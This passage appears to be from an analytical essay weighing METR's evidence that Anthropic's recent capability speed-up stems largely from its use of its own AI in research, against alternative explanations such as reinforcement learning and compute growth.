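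They do not rule out a mixture of the two. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, so dprkay infers that they are different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. If so, they add less information than two separate models would, as with the checkpoints in Choshen and colleagues' scaling laws.

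METR could also check Anthropic's compute directly, and it is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. An outsider with uncertain estimates for a few models could not have established this. METR also considered a wave of hiring, new data and a single research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

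The 80 percent figure has much weaker support than the 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In informal polls, staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's overall range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, is also wider than the statistical interval. Infobae reports that this is partly because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

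nostalgebraist offers another explanation, that Anthropic's break is the one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. Both labs roughly doubled their pace once, and nobody credited the earlier doubling to AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both, Anthropic's new trend should stay straight, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the main cause, the trend should keep steepening as the assistants improve. METR's finding that the contribution of AI has been growing favours its own explanation, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind it.

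Complete records from one lab would not resolve this, because Anthropic's use of AI in research, its reinforcement learning and its general know-how all increased over the same year, and there is no otherwise identical lab that lacked one of these changes. Comparisons with other labs could help if the labs adopted these methods at different times and published comparable records. So far, OpenAI has explained a fall in loss that began in February 2026, and METR has explained a rise in benchmark scores that began in October 2025. OpenAI attributes much of the fall to compute, while METR rules out faster compute growth at Anthropic. Both explanations could be correct.
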